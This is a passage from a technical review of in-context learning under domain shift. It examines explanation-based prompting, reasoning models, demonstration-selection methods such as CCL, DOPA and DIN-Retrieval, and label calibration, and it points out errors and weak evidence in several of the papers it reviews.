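X²-ICL did best on all eight adversarial sets for GPT-4o, and on at least six for each of the other models. It cost about 0.43 cents per text, nearly five times the 0.09 cents for plain demonstrations, because the prompts and answers were longer.

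On question pairs, X²-ICL raised accuracy by 5.7 points on PAWS but lowered it by 4.8 on QQP. Judging by the variation between the four runs, the standard error of each difference is about two points, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance. With Phi-4, accuracy fell further on QQP, from 81.1% to 70.8%, and rose by 6.5 points on PAWS.

One possible cause is that arguing for "no" draws attention to small differences in wording. In one demonstration, one question asks how someone can "be like" the television character Sheldon Cooper, and the other asks how someone can "become like" him. The argument for "no" is that one asks whether it is possible and the other asks for the steps. QQP's annotators ignored this distinction, but in PAWS a small change in wording often changes the meaning. A model that became stricter about what counts as the same question could therefore do better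 on PAWS and worse on QQP without understanding either dataset better.

These tests measure resistance to shortcuts more than the effect of a change of subject. HANS and PAWS, for instance, are difficult because their paired sentences share many words, not because of their topics. The ANLI results involve even less of a shift. ANLI consists of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool models, and the demonstrations for round 1 came from that round's own training data. Honda and Oka chose these demonstrations because ANLI's texts are much longer than those in other inference datasets. They still count the test as out of distribution because different people wrote the training and test items. But by the usual definition of a domain, the rise from 70.7% to 77.4% is an improvement within one domain.

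### Reasons in the examples or reasoning in the answer

X-ICL adds reasons to the demonstrations and has the model write its own reason before answering. Honda and Oka separated these two changes by giving GPT-4o plain demonstrations and telling it to think step by step.

| Method for GPT-4o | ANLI round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain demonstrations | 70.7 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Plain demonstrations, "think step by step" | 74.9 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
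| X-ICL | 75.6 | 63.9 | 65.1 |
| X-ICL, three sampled answers | 76.0 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| X²-ICL | 77.4 | 67.6 | 67.7 |

Step-by-step reasoning alone did about as well as X-ICL, so there is little sign that the reasons in the demonstrations usefully narrowed the possible rules for GPT-4o on these tests. This may be because GPT-4o had already learned what inference means and could identify the task without the demonstrations.

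X²-ICL scored about two points higher than step-by-step reasoning. Its demonstrations seem to teach a procedure, since GPT-4o often failed to argue for each label when the prompt asked it to without demonstrating how. Combining three X-ICL answers, which roughly approximates the sum in the formula, didn't match X²-ICL either.

The experiments lack a run in which the demonstrations include reasons but the model answers with only a label. If accuracy were higher in that run than with plain demonstrations, that would show the model had learned something from the reasons themselves.

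### Explanations from another reasoning domain

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval*, compared X-ICL with zero-shot prompts while testing their own way of choosing demonstrations. The demonstrations came from a different benchmark than the test questions. X-ICL scored lower than zero-shot in 26 of 36 comparisons, and in 23 of those 26 the gap was 1.5 points or less. The largest drop was on ProntoQA's logic puzzles, where Llama 3.1 8B fell from 88.8% to 81.0% with arithmetic examples from GSM8K.

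This evidence is seriously flawed because all 36 X-ICL scores are identical to the paper's scores for Set-BSR, a method that selects demonstrations without explanations. Two different methods are unlikely to match to a tenth of a point every time, so one set is probably a copying error, and the losses may not be X-ICL's. Even if they are, they could come from the examples rather than the explanations, because the zero-shot prompts already had the models reason step by step and there was no run with plain demonstrations from the other benchmark.

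*EffiReason-Bench* (2025) instead varied the style of reasoning in the worked examples. It tested Qwen2.5 7B with examples from another domain, such as mathematics examples before commonsense questions. Full step-by-step solutions gave the most stable accuracy, while two highly compressed styles transferred poorly. Accuracy varied more when the domains were distant, even with full solutions.

### Models trained to reason at length

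Developers now train many models to reason at length before answering, which could make explanations in the prompt unnecessary. The most direct evidence is from Honda and Oka's tests of the small DeepSeek-R1 model. X²-ICL raised its accuracy from 55.9% to 63.6% on ANLI round 1 and from 74.7% to 81.7% on HANS, but lowered it from 48.6% to 42.0% on PAWS. The model also gained 6.5 points on ordinary SNLI, so X²-ICL seems to have helped it with inference in general.

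Worked examples can considerably reduce accuracy in mathematics and science. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models detailed solutions to problems similar to each test question. One example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. Accuracy fell less on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

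Models sometimes copied steps from an example that only looked similar to the new problem. In one case, both problems used the digits 1 to 8. The example's solution split the digits into two groups with sums near 18 to make two numbers as close as possible. The model took this shortcut from the detailed explanation and reused it in a question about divisibility by 22, where it was wrong. Accuracy partly recovered when the model wrote its reasoning with the example in view and then answered without the example.

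Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the opposite in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. Step-by-step prompts, with or without examples, improved accuracy in 72% of their comparisons on mathematics. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, five worked examples raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to 43.3%. But the 8-billion-parameter version scored 36.7% with no help, so the larger model's 10.0% seems to reflect a failure in that setup more than a limit of ability. Without examples, the larger model also interrupted itself with remarks like "Wait" over 400 times per problem, compared with fewer than three times when given examples, so the examples may have helped mainly by stopping it from repeatedly going back over its reasoning.

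The style of the examples explains some of the harm. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Mathstral, a mathematics model, on GSM8K. It scored 83.8% when given only the problem, at most 74.2% with the dataset's own solutions as examples, and up to 85.5% with solutions it had written. This supports the suspicion that GSM8K's short solutions lowered Gemma 3's accuracy on the same benchmark by making it reason less carefully.

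Written reasoning may be less useful when the model has to infer the rule from the examples, as in the genre prompts. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports that written reasoning lowered accuracy on such tasks, and that long-reasoning models did no better than ordinary models answering directly, despite writing about 40 times as much. Examples without explanations can still help a reasoning model learn how people apply a set of labels. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the full DeepSeek-R1 model's accuracy at rating product reviews on a five-level scale rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30.

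There appears to be no published test of X-ICL or X²-ICL on the strongest reasoning models of 2026, or with off-topic genre demonstrations. In the genre experiment, the model writing the explanations would have to know what Class 1 and Class 2 mean. If it had to guess, it might explain the Bill Bryson review's label by saying that the text is about hiking, which would strengthen the topic shortcut. One human-written explanation per class would prevent this, but it would reveal that the task is about genre, much as the feature list in the detailed prompt does.

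## Choosing examples that carry over to another domain

Besides adding instructions or explanations to the prompt, someone with a large labelled collection from another domain can choose which of its texts to use as demonstrations. The standard method is nearest-neighbour retrieval, which picks the texts whose embeddings are closest to that of the test text. Zhu and colleagues note that this can work much better than random choice. It is unreliable across domains, however, and researchers have proposed several alternatives. Some of them raise accuracy, but there is very little evidence that they do so by making the model rely less on surface features.

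### Similarity scores follow topic

An embedding summarises a whole text, so a similarity score mixes subject, style and purpose. Suppose topic makes up 80% of the score and genre 20%. The test text is an album review, and the collection contains a review of a religious book and a news item about a film studio. If their topics match the album review's by 0.1 and 0.5, the scores are

book review: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28

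news item: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40

The news item wins, although only the book review has the right label.

In the theory by Zhu and colleagues, retrieval makes the error fall faster as demonstrations are added, provided that the collection is large and its labels suit the target. The error also falls faster when texts with similar vectors tend to share a label. This is less likely for genre labels when topic dominates the vectors, because a review and a news item about the same film will be close together. Retrieval might still help in the genre experiments by finding demonstrations closer to the test topic. There appears to be no published test of which effect is larger.

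On the BOSS benchmark, nearest-neighbour retrieval often did worse than choosing demonstrations at random. Xu and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 3B averaged 53.7% on the three toxicity sets with the most similar demonstrations and 59.5% with random ones. Most of this difference comes from the set of machine-written texts. On the other two sets, retrieval scored only 1.1 and 1.9 points lower.

This was also the largest loss in the study. Across six open models and three classification tasks, retrieval had the lower average in 13 of 18 cases. On sentiment, it was lower for every model, but never by more than 1.4 points. On finding the names of people and places, retrieval helped small models, raising GPT2-XL's score from 27.8 to 52.8 and Qwen3 1.7B's from 27.3 to 44.7, while Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 gained nothing. Perhaps a similar sentence shows a weak model what to mark.

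Long, Wang and Pan (2023) found a similar contrast between models in an earlier study, *Adapt in Contexts*. They gave GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-Alpaca five labelled examples from another domain. In the sentiment task, the examples and tests came from reviews of different types of Amazon product, such as books and electronics. In the name-recognition task, the examples came from news and the tests from finance, social media and biomedicine. The table gives averages over six pairs of domains for each task.

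| Model and task | No demonstrations | Random | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, sentiment (accuracy) | 71.6 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-3.5, names (F1) | 26.3 | 31.1 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA-Alpaca, sentiment (accuracy) | 61.5 | 55.9 | 63.9 |
| LLaMA-Alpaca, names (F1) | 16.6 | 21.6 | 24.9 |

Random examples beat retrieved ones in all twelve comparisons for GPT-3.5, although the average difference on sentiment was under a point. Long and colleagues suggest that varied examples help a model understand the task, but they did not test this. Retrieved examples still beat having none in nine of the twelve GPT-3.5 comparisons, so examples from another domain usually helped, even though retrieval was a worse way to choose them than random selection. For LLaMA-Alpaca, retrieved examples beat random ones in eleven of twelve comparisons.

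Even within a domain, the nearest examples are not always the best. In *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, Song, Li and Xu (2026) retrieved the 20 nearest candidates for each text in five ordinary datasets and had a model built for yes-or-no decisions judge which would be useful. Using the eight it rated highest, instead of the eight nearest, raised the average accuracy of two small models by 3.3 to 6.3 points. A change of domain therefore doesn't explain all of the weakness of similarity retrieval.

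A collection can also mix many tasks. In *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions*, Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025) took three examples from each of 28 tasks and used them for questions from 12 tasks. They shortlisted examples by similarity, then ranked them by an estimate of how much training on each one would reduce the error on the test question. This method scored 0.37 points higher than the best of the usual measures with three demonstrations, and 1.45 points higher with five.

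### Training with unlabelled text from the test domain

Collecting texts from a new domain is usually easy, and labelling them is the expensive part. Long and colleagues therefore took each labelled source text and retrieved the five most similar unlabelled texts from the target domain. They placed these beside the source text and trained the model to do two things at once: predict the source text's label and predict words in the target texts. For RoBERTa, the loss to minimise was

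−log p(y | x, c) − λ log p(t | x, c)

where x is the source text, y is its label, c is the set of target texts with 15% of their tokens hidden, and t is the hidden tokens. They set λ to 0.2. For LLaMA 7B, the model predicted every token in the sequence, including the target texts and the label.

This training changes the model's weights, so it isn't in-context learning as defined here, but it shows how much the choice of surrounding text can matter. The table gives LLaMA's accuracy on sentiment, averaged over the six pairs of product types, with one training run for each.

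| Text added during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0 |
| Random target texts | 62.4 |
| Similar source texts | 67.6 |
| Similar target texts, predicting the label only | 72.9 |
| Similar target texts, predicting every token | 74.0 |

Adding random target texts lowered accuracy by almost ten points. Long and colleagues suspect that these texts often expressed the opposite sentiment to the source text. If so, retrieving similar texts helped here partly by finding ones with the same sentiment, which is what the model has to identify in this task. The full method was only two points better than training without any added text, and it improved LLaMA at finding names in just four of six cases.

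### Ranking examples by a learned cause

Choosing examples by similarity can fail badly when a collection contains several tasks. *CCL* (Byun, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure whether two texts pose the same underlying problem instead. In its example, the test question asks how many bananas are left after Tom eats 3 out of 7. One candidate says that Tom has bought a banana 3 times in the past 7 days and asks how he feels. The other asks how many of a server's 10 graphics processors are free if 4 are in use. The second candidate requires the same subtraction as the test question, even though the first shares more words with it.

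Causal-aware in-context learning (CCL) assumes that two hidden variables produce each text. One, c, represents the problem and determines the answer. The other, s, represents features of the domain. When the domain changes, s changes and c stays the same.

Byun and colleagues estimate both variables with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the data and a decoder reconstructs it. The basic version of this method maximises

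E[log p(x | c, s)] − KL(q(c, s | x) ‖ p(c, s))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the text x. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to keep the encoder's estimates, q, close to a chosen starting distribution, p. CCL's encoder also takes in written descriptions of the task and the dataset, and its training objective includes the assumption that c determines the answer.

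After training, the method stores c for every example in the collection. It then estimates c for the test text and uses the examples with the closest values as demonstrations. It does not change the language model that answers the question.

The assumption about c does not guarantee that c excludes topic. If most travel texts in the collection are reviews, topic helps to predict the answer, so an encoder can improve its training score by storing topic in c. The paper's theoretical result shows that two texts can be close in their embeddings and far apart in c. This is a reason to distrust embeddings, but it is not evidence that the learned c is the right one.

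The research group MLAI-Yonsei reports average accuracy in its *CCL* code repository. The results include four tasks from outside the collection: judging whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), everyday physical reasoning, working out what a pronoun refers to, and classifying the sentiment of Yelp reviews.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 64.7 | 80.6 | 93.4 |
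| LLM-R, a trained retriever | 60.1 | 80.4 | 93.9 |
| Choice by k-means clustering | 65.7 | 81.3 | 91.8 |
| CCL | 75.7 | 81.4 | 94.0 |

CCL has the highest average for all three models, but its lead is large only for Llama. Nearly three-quarters of Llama's 11-point gain over zero-shot comes from QNLI, where accuracy rose from 43.4% to 75.2%. QNLI has two possible answers, so Llama's zero-shot score is worse than guessing, possibly because it often failed to answer in the required form. Almost any demonstrations could help with that, and those chosen by clustering raised accuracy to 68.1%. GPT-4o's gain over zero-shot depends on eight more correct answers among 273 pronoun questions.

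The four-task results also don't include a comparison with ordinary nearest-neighbour retrieval. MLAI-Yonsei reports one for MGSM, arithmetic problems translated into several languages. In languages missing from the collection, CCL scored 91.8% and nearest-neighbour retrieval 91.0%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 1,000 questions, in which case the difference would be eight questions. MGSM suits the method well because a problem has the same answer in every language, while an album review and a review of a religious book have much less in common.

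Byun and colleagues checked what the variables contain by setting c or s to zero, reconstructing the embedding and looking at which words were closest to it. They conclude that c holds information about the task and s about the domain. This is evidence about the retriever, but it doesn't show which features of the demonstrations the language model uses.

Finding the right variables may not be enough to improve performance out of distribution. *Does Learning the Right Latent Variables Necessarily Improve In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes transformers with an added bottleneck that pushed them to extract task-relevant variables. The bottleneck learned to extract them, but the rest of the network used them poorly, and performance generally did not improve. This doesn't contradict CCL's results, because the experiment changed the model and CCL changes only the prompt.

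### Choosing without any text from the test domain

Xu and colleagues designed their method, DOPA, for cases where the only available text from the target domain is the one to be classified. It uses two versions of a language model. The "source proxy" is a copy trained on the labelled source data, and the "target proxy" is the original model. Both assign a perplexity to each source text, which is high when the model finds the text surprising:

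PPL(x) = exp(−(1/m) Σ log P(wᵢ | earlier words))

where m is the number of tokens and wᵢ is one of them. The score of a text is

S(x) = log PPL_target(x) − log PPL_source(x)

DOPA keeps the 800 texts with the lowest scores. Suppose two texts have a log perplexity of 3.4 under the original model, and the source-trained copy gives 3.0 for the first and 3.3 for the second. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.1, so DOPA selects the second text before the first because source training changed its log perplexity less.

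The name "target proxy" is misleading because the original model has no information about which domain is the target. The same 800 reviews would be used for tweets, film reviews or any other test set. The score can therefore identify texts that are unusual for the source, but not texts that resemble a particular target. Another problem is that the source proxy learns to predict labels, according to the paper's training formula, while the score depends on how well it predicts the texts themselves.

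The second stage does use the test text. DOPA starts with the most similar of the 800 texts, one for each possible label, and goes through the rest in order of similarity. It adds a text only if the average distance between the demonstrations does not fall:

distance between i and j = √(Dᵀ Σ⁻¹ D)

Here D is the difference between their embeddings and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings across the collection. This Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to differences in directions where texts rarely differ. For example, if two demonstrations are 4 apart, a candidate at distances of 3 and 6 from them is added because it raises the average pairwise distance to 4.3, while one at distances of 3 and 4 is rejected because it lowers the average to 3.7. The process stops at three demonstrations per label.

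#### The error bound

Xu and colleagues support the score with a theorem. It concerns the ratio between a text's true probabilities in the two domains, and says that using proxies changes the logarithm of this ratio by at most

ε_t/m_t + ε_s/m_s

where ε_t and ε_s are upper limits on the KL divergence between each true distribution and its proxy, and m_t and m_s are the lowest probabilities that the distributions give to any text.

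The theorem is false as stated. Take a world with only two texts, each with a true target probability of 0.5. Let the target proxy give them 0.6 and 0.4, and let the source proxy be exact. Then

ε_t = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020

and the bound is 0.020/0.4 ≈ 0.05. But the error for the second text is ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.22, more than four times the bound. The proof assumes that no single text can contribute more to the divergence than the total. Contributions can be negative, however, and here −0.091 and 0.112 nearly cancel out.

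A correct bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how far two probabilities can differ when the divergence is small:

√(ε_t/2)/m_t + √(ε_s/2)/m_s

In the example this gives a bound of 0.25, which covers the error. The bound would still be useless for real text because the lowest probabilities are so small. If each word of a 50-word review has a probability of 1 in 20, the whole review has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵, and dividing by it makes the bound enormous. The case for DOPA therefore depends on its experimental results.

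#### Results on BOSS

Across sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and natural language inference, DOPA had a higher average score than random selection for all six open models. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 7.2 points and were about two points overall. On named-entity recognition, GPT-4o mini scored 34.1 with either random or nearest-neighbour examples and 44.8 with DOPA, although the perplexities DOPA uses had to come from Llama 3.2 3B.

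The inference scores are weak evidence about any method, because the best average for any open model was 40.5%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Gemma 2 2B scored between 32.9% and 33.7% on two of the three test sets, regardless of how its demonstrations were chosen. With Llama 3.2 3B, DOPA scored 0.5 points higher than random choice on inference, which is no larger than the standard error of each score, since the test had at most 9,000 sentence pairs.

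Xu and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. The table compares these results for Llama 3.2 3B with those of the two simple methods.

| Choice of demonstrations | Sentiment | Toxicity | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.0 | 59.5 | 38.7 |
| Most similar | 54.6 | 53.7 | 38.7 |
| DOPA without the perplexity score | 55.8 | 59.4 | 38.4 |
| DOPA without the diversity rule | 56.6 | 58.7 | 38.7 |
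| DOPA without similarity | 56.2 | 57.6 | 37.2 |
| Full DOPA | 59.3 | 59.9 | 39.2 |

On toxicity, similarity retrieval scores below random choice, and the full method scores barely above it. Most of the full method's gain over similarity retrieval remains without the perplexity score. The version without that score is supposed to rely on similarity alone, but it scores 5.7 points higher than ordinary similarity retrieval, presumably because it keeps the diversity rule. Removing similarity lowered the four-task average more than removing either of the other parts, so similarity to the test text is still useful in combination with them.

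The full combination clearly helps only on sentiment, where replacing the target proxy with the larger Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy from 59.3% to 57.4%. A better general language model should be a better stand-in for an unknown domain and so raise accuracy. The drop therefore fits the view that the score mainly measures what the source training changed.

The printed examples suggest another reason for the gains. For the short film review "A sour, nasty offering", DOPA chose two short, blunt complaints, one of them "I don't like anything about this product", while the examples chosen by similarity retrieval included a long complaint about tinned fruit. Xu and colleagues describe this as matching the style of the test text and acknowledge that perplexity may favour shorter texts. Length and tone are surface features in a sentiment task. If DOPA works by matching them, it makes the demonstrations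 more like the test text but doesn't necessarily teach the model a rule that holds in every domain.

### Neurons meant to respond alike in both domains

DIN-Retrieval, a method by Yan and colleagues, compares texts by the activity of a small set of neurons in a language model. These "domain-invariant neurons" (DIN) are supposed to respond in the same way to the source and target domains. The method requires labelled source examples, unlabelled target questions and access to the model's activations.

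The first step is to average each neuron's activation over the tokens of a text, then over all the texts of each domain. The paper converts these domain averages into standardised scores:

z_S = (a − μ)/σ and z_T = (b − μ)/σ

where a is the neuron's average in the source domain, b is its average in the target domain, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over the texts of both domains together. It keeps neurons for which both scores are above a threshold τ or both are below −τ. If there are too many, it keeps those with the largest scores.

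These formulas can't select any neurons when τ is positive. If w is the source's share of the texts, then μ = wa + (1 − w)b, so

a − μ = (1 − w)(a − b)

b − μ = −w(a − b)

One score is positive and the other negative, unless a and b are equal, when both are zero. For example, if the two sets are the same size, a neuron that averages 2 on arithmetic and 6 on logic has a pooled mean of 4, so its arithmetic score is negative and its logic score is positive.

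The experiments must have used a different calculation from the printed one. The scores may compare each neuron with the others in its layer, which would allow a neuron to score high in both domains. But a neuron that is always highly active may hardly distinguish one question from another. Retrieval needs neurons whose activation varies with the type of problem, and a stable average doesn't guarantee such variation.

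The remaining steps are simpler. The method joins the activations of the chosen neurons into one vector for each text and measures the cosine similarity between vectors. It then picks two demonstrations one at a time, each with the highest value of

λ × similarity to the question − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to a demonstration already chosen

The second part of the formula discourages near-duplicates.

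#### The pruning test

To show that the neurons matter, Yan and colleagues removed them from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B at a time and measured perplexity. Removing them from the sixth layer from the end raised perplexity on the source domain by 7.99%, while removing the same number of random neurons raised it by 0.07%. Across that layer and the next four, the increases ranged from 5.2% to 8.1%.

This is good evidence that the model needs these neurons to predict text, but weaker evidence that they carry reasoning from one domain to another. If the selection favours neurons with large activations, removing them would do a lot of damage whether or not they behave alike in both domains. A fairer control would remove other neurons with equally large activations and compare both perplexity and accuracy on logic questions.

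A second test compared retrieval using the chosen neurons with retrieval using random ones. The demonstrations were arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and the test questions were logic problems from FOLIO.

| Model | No demonstrations | Random neurons | Chosen neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.8 | 59.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.4 | 68.8 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.7 | 84.0 | 85.5 |

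The chosen neurons were better by 1.5 to 3.3 points, which is the best evidence for the method. For Llama, though, random neurons gave almost two-thirds of the gain over zero-shot, so much of that gain came from having arithmetic demonstrations at all.

#### Gains over zero-shot

The main experiment tests nine models on four pairs of datasets, using GSM8K, FOLIO and ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles. Several of the paper's averages are wrong. For example, Qwen2.5 14B's four scores average 86.7% zero-shot and 88.2% with DIN-Retrieval, but the paper reports 84.2% and 86.2%. The corrected gain is 1.4 points, not 2.0. Across all nine models, the recalculated gain is 0.9 points.

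| Demonstrations and test | Average gain over zero-shot |
|---|---|
| GSM8K to FOLIO | 2.7 |
| GSM8K to ProntoQA | 0.6 |
| FOLIO to GSM8K | 0.3 |
| ProntoQA to GSM8K | 0.1 |

The gains on arithmetic are small enough to be well within the noise. Each model has two zero-shot scores on GSM8K, one for each source of demonstrations. These should be the same apart from random variation, because a zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations, but they differ by 0.5 points on average and by as much as 1.2. DIN-Retrieval's own scores also differ by up to 1.1 points between two tables that report the same experiments.

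The gains on FOLIO are larger, and all nine are positive. They reach 7.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.5 for Gemma 3 12B. It is hard to tell whether DIN-Retrieval beats other ways of choosing examples, because the scores for the only other retrieval method tested, Set-BSR, may result from the copying error already mentioned.

Yan and colleagues attribute the gains to demonstrations with the same reasoning structure as the question. In the two cases they print in full, the demonstrations also share the question's subject. For a question about the video game The Legend of Zelda, the method retrieved a problem about Scrabble champions. For a question about students and school events, it retrieved a problem about students attending school. With only two cases, the match in subject may be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if the chosen neurons responded to topic.

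The second case is a poor example of a demonstration correcting the model's reasoning. With the demonstration, the model wrongly infers that the premises contradict each other. Its steps imply only that the student cannot both chaperone dances and be very engaged with school events.

### Whether the choices remove a topic shortcut

A selection method could remove a topic shortcut by including texts that break it, such as a news item on a subject that otherwise appears only in reviews. To do this deliberately, it would have to use the topics and labels of all the demonstrations together. CCL ranks each example by its closeness to the test text. DIN-Retrieval and DOPA also compare the demonstrations with one another, but their diversity rules don't use the labels.

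Suppose a prompt has four texts about religion and four about markets. Topic perfectly predicts genre if all the religious texts are reviews and all the market texts are news, but not at all if each topic is split evenly between the two genres. DOPA's diversity rule scores both sets the same because the average distance between the texts is the same. It may even favour sets in which the two genres have very different topics, if those sets are more spread out.

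The evaluations of the four methods don't measure how well topic predicts the labels in the chosen demonstrations, or compare those demonstrations with ones from the test domain. They therefore show some gains in accuracy, but not whether the out-of-domain gap shrank or the model relied less on surface features. The genre collection would suit a direct test because every text has topic scores. An experimenter could apply each method to the off-topic texts and calculate how well topic alone separates the classes in each prompt. The results would support the surface-feature explanation if accuracy improved mainly in the prompts where topic no longer separated the classes.

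A simpler approach is to balance the topics by hand, as Zhou and colleagues did with concepts such as food. Balancing made little difference to accuracy in their experiments, but it might matter more in the genre prompts, which do not name the task.

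## Correcting output probabilities and internal activations

Calibration adjusts the probabilities that a model gives to the labels, and steering changes its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. Neither method changes the demonstrations. Calibration can correct a bias toward one label, but it can't make a model sort texts by genre instead of topic. Steering might be able to, and it could also directly test whether surface features cause the loss of accuracy across domains, though nobody seems to have used it for this yet.

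### Preferences for a label

A model's answer can depend on details of the prompt that are irrelevant to the task. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 two film reviews as demonstrations. The model classified sentiment with 88.5% accuracy when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive review came first. They found that GPT-3 is biased toward labels that appear often in the demonstrations, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training data. On a balanced dataset with 14 categories, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

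Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the preference by replacing the test text with something that has no content, such as "N/A". It then divides each label's probability by the probability for the contentless input:

score(y) = p(y | x, D) / p(y | "N/A", D)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to Review and 0.3 to News for a test text, but 0.8 and 0.2 for "N/A". Dividing the first pair by the second gives 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for Review and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for News. Rescaling these to sum to one gives 0.37 and 0.63, so the answer changes from Review to News. This happens because Review was less likely with the test text than with "N/A".

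The table shows GPT-3's accuracy with four demonstrations, averaged over five random selections.

| Task | 2.7 billion parameters, before | After | 175 billion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 43.3 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| Question type | 25.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 | 69.7 |
| Sentiment | 59.1 | 79.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| Whether one text follows from another | 44.0 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 60.4 |

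The researchers did not balance the labels among the demonstrations, so some of these gains come from correcting the preference this imbalance created. The genre experiments used five demonstrations per class, so there was less of this preference to correct.

### Words from the test domain

The vocabulary of a domain can also bias a model towards a label. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, tested GPT-J on a set of tweets, about half of which were hateful. The model favoured neither "neutral" nor "hate" when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 95% when given random words from the tweets.

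"N/A" cannot reveal this preference, so their method, domain-context calibration, uses words from the unlabelled test texts. It divides by the average

p̄(y | D) = (1/M) Σ_j p(y | r_j, D)

where each r_j is a random string of these words, as long as a typical test text, and M is 20. On three tweet datasets with strong preferences of this kind, GPT-3 had an average macro-F1 score (the mean of the F1 scores for each class) of 47.4 with eight demonstrations. Contextual calibration raised it to 49.8 and domain-context calibration to 61.8. Doubling the number of demonstrations hardly changed the uncorrected score.

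This preference may be weak in the genre experiments, which called the classes Class 1 and Class 2. When Fei and colleagues renamed their classes X and Y, calibrating with words from the tweets gave similar results to calibrating with other English words.

### The topic of the demonstrations

The subject matter of the demonstrations can also push a model towards a label. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, had GPT-J sort news articles into four categories. They wrote four prompts with the same labels in the same order, but the articles in each prompt leaned towards one subject. The business prompt, for instance, included an article about Manchester United's television revenue. The table gives the average probability of each label over 100 test articles, 25 from each category.

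| Subject of the demonstrations | World | Sports | Business | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Sports | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Business | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Technology | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Every label was most probable when the demonstrations leaned towards its subject. Topic can therefore affect predictions even when every class shares it. However, this result comes from one small model with one prompt per subject, and the labels are names of subjects. A prompt full of business news may make the word "business" more likely, which could not happen with the labels "Class 1" and "Class 2".

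To correct the preference, in-context calibration removes each demonstration in turn and has the model label it using the others. It does this once with the original text and once with the words shuffled, then averages the results:

prior(y) = (1/K) Σ_i [λ p(y | x_i, D₋ᵢ) + (1 − λ) p(y | shuffled x_i, D₋ᵢ)]

Here K is the number of demonstrations, D₋ᵢ is the set without demonstration i, and λ is usually 0.5. Dividing by this prior raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 over 27 datasets from 0.48 to 0.60. When Jang and colleagues replaced the label names with arbitrary numbers, the same correction raised the average from 0.40 to 0.49.

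In-context calibration could miss a preference that appears only in the test domain. Suppose a model labels 50% of travel texts as reviews, but 80% of history texts. Travel demonstrations would then show no preference to correct, while random words from the history texts might. None of the three papers tests this, because their demonstrations and test texts always came from the same dataset.

### Why calibration cannot replace a wrong feature

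For a given prompt, all three methods divide by the same numbers whatever the test text is. With two labels, this subtracts a constant from the log odds:

corrected log odds = log(p₁/p₂) − log(c₁/c₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the original probabilities and c₁ and c₂ are the estimated preferences. In the worked example, the model now has to give Review a probability above 0.8, instead of 0.5, for the answer to be Review. But calibration does not change which texts the model considers more likely to be reviews than others.

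A model that associates travel with reviews might give the label Review a probability of 0.3 for the review of the politician's memoir and 0.7 for the report that an airline will close its Lisbon route. With a threshold of 0.5, both labels are wrong. Raising the threshold above 0.7 labels both texts News, and lowering it below 0.3 labels both Review, so one label is right in either case. No threshold makes both labels right, because the model gives Review a higher probability for the news report than for the actual review.

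Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025) derive this limit for a wider family of calibration methods in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes contextual calibration as rotating the boundary between labels. For two labels, the descriptions agree because dividing the probabilities rotates the boundary on a plot of raw probabilities and shifts it on a log-odds scale.

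Gundem and colleagues propose supervised calibration, which can also reverse the model's ranking. For two labels, it uses

corrected log odds = w × original log odds + b

and a negative w turns the model's preferences upside down. To learn w and b, it hides some demonstrations and has the model label them using the rest. On a five-level sentiment task, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2 7B from 24% to 44%, partly through a negative weight. Across nine datasets and three models, the average gain in macro-F1 was 11.1 points.

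A reversal would correct both answers in the airline example, but supervised calibration would not learn to make one, because it is trained on the demonstrations, where the topic rule gives the right labels.

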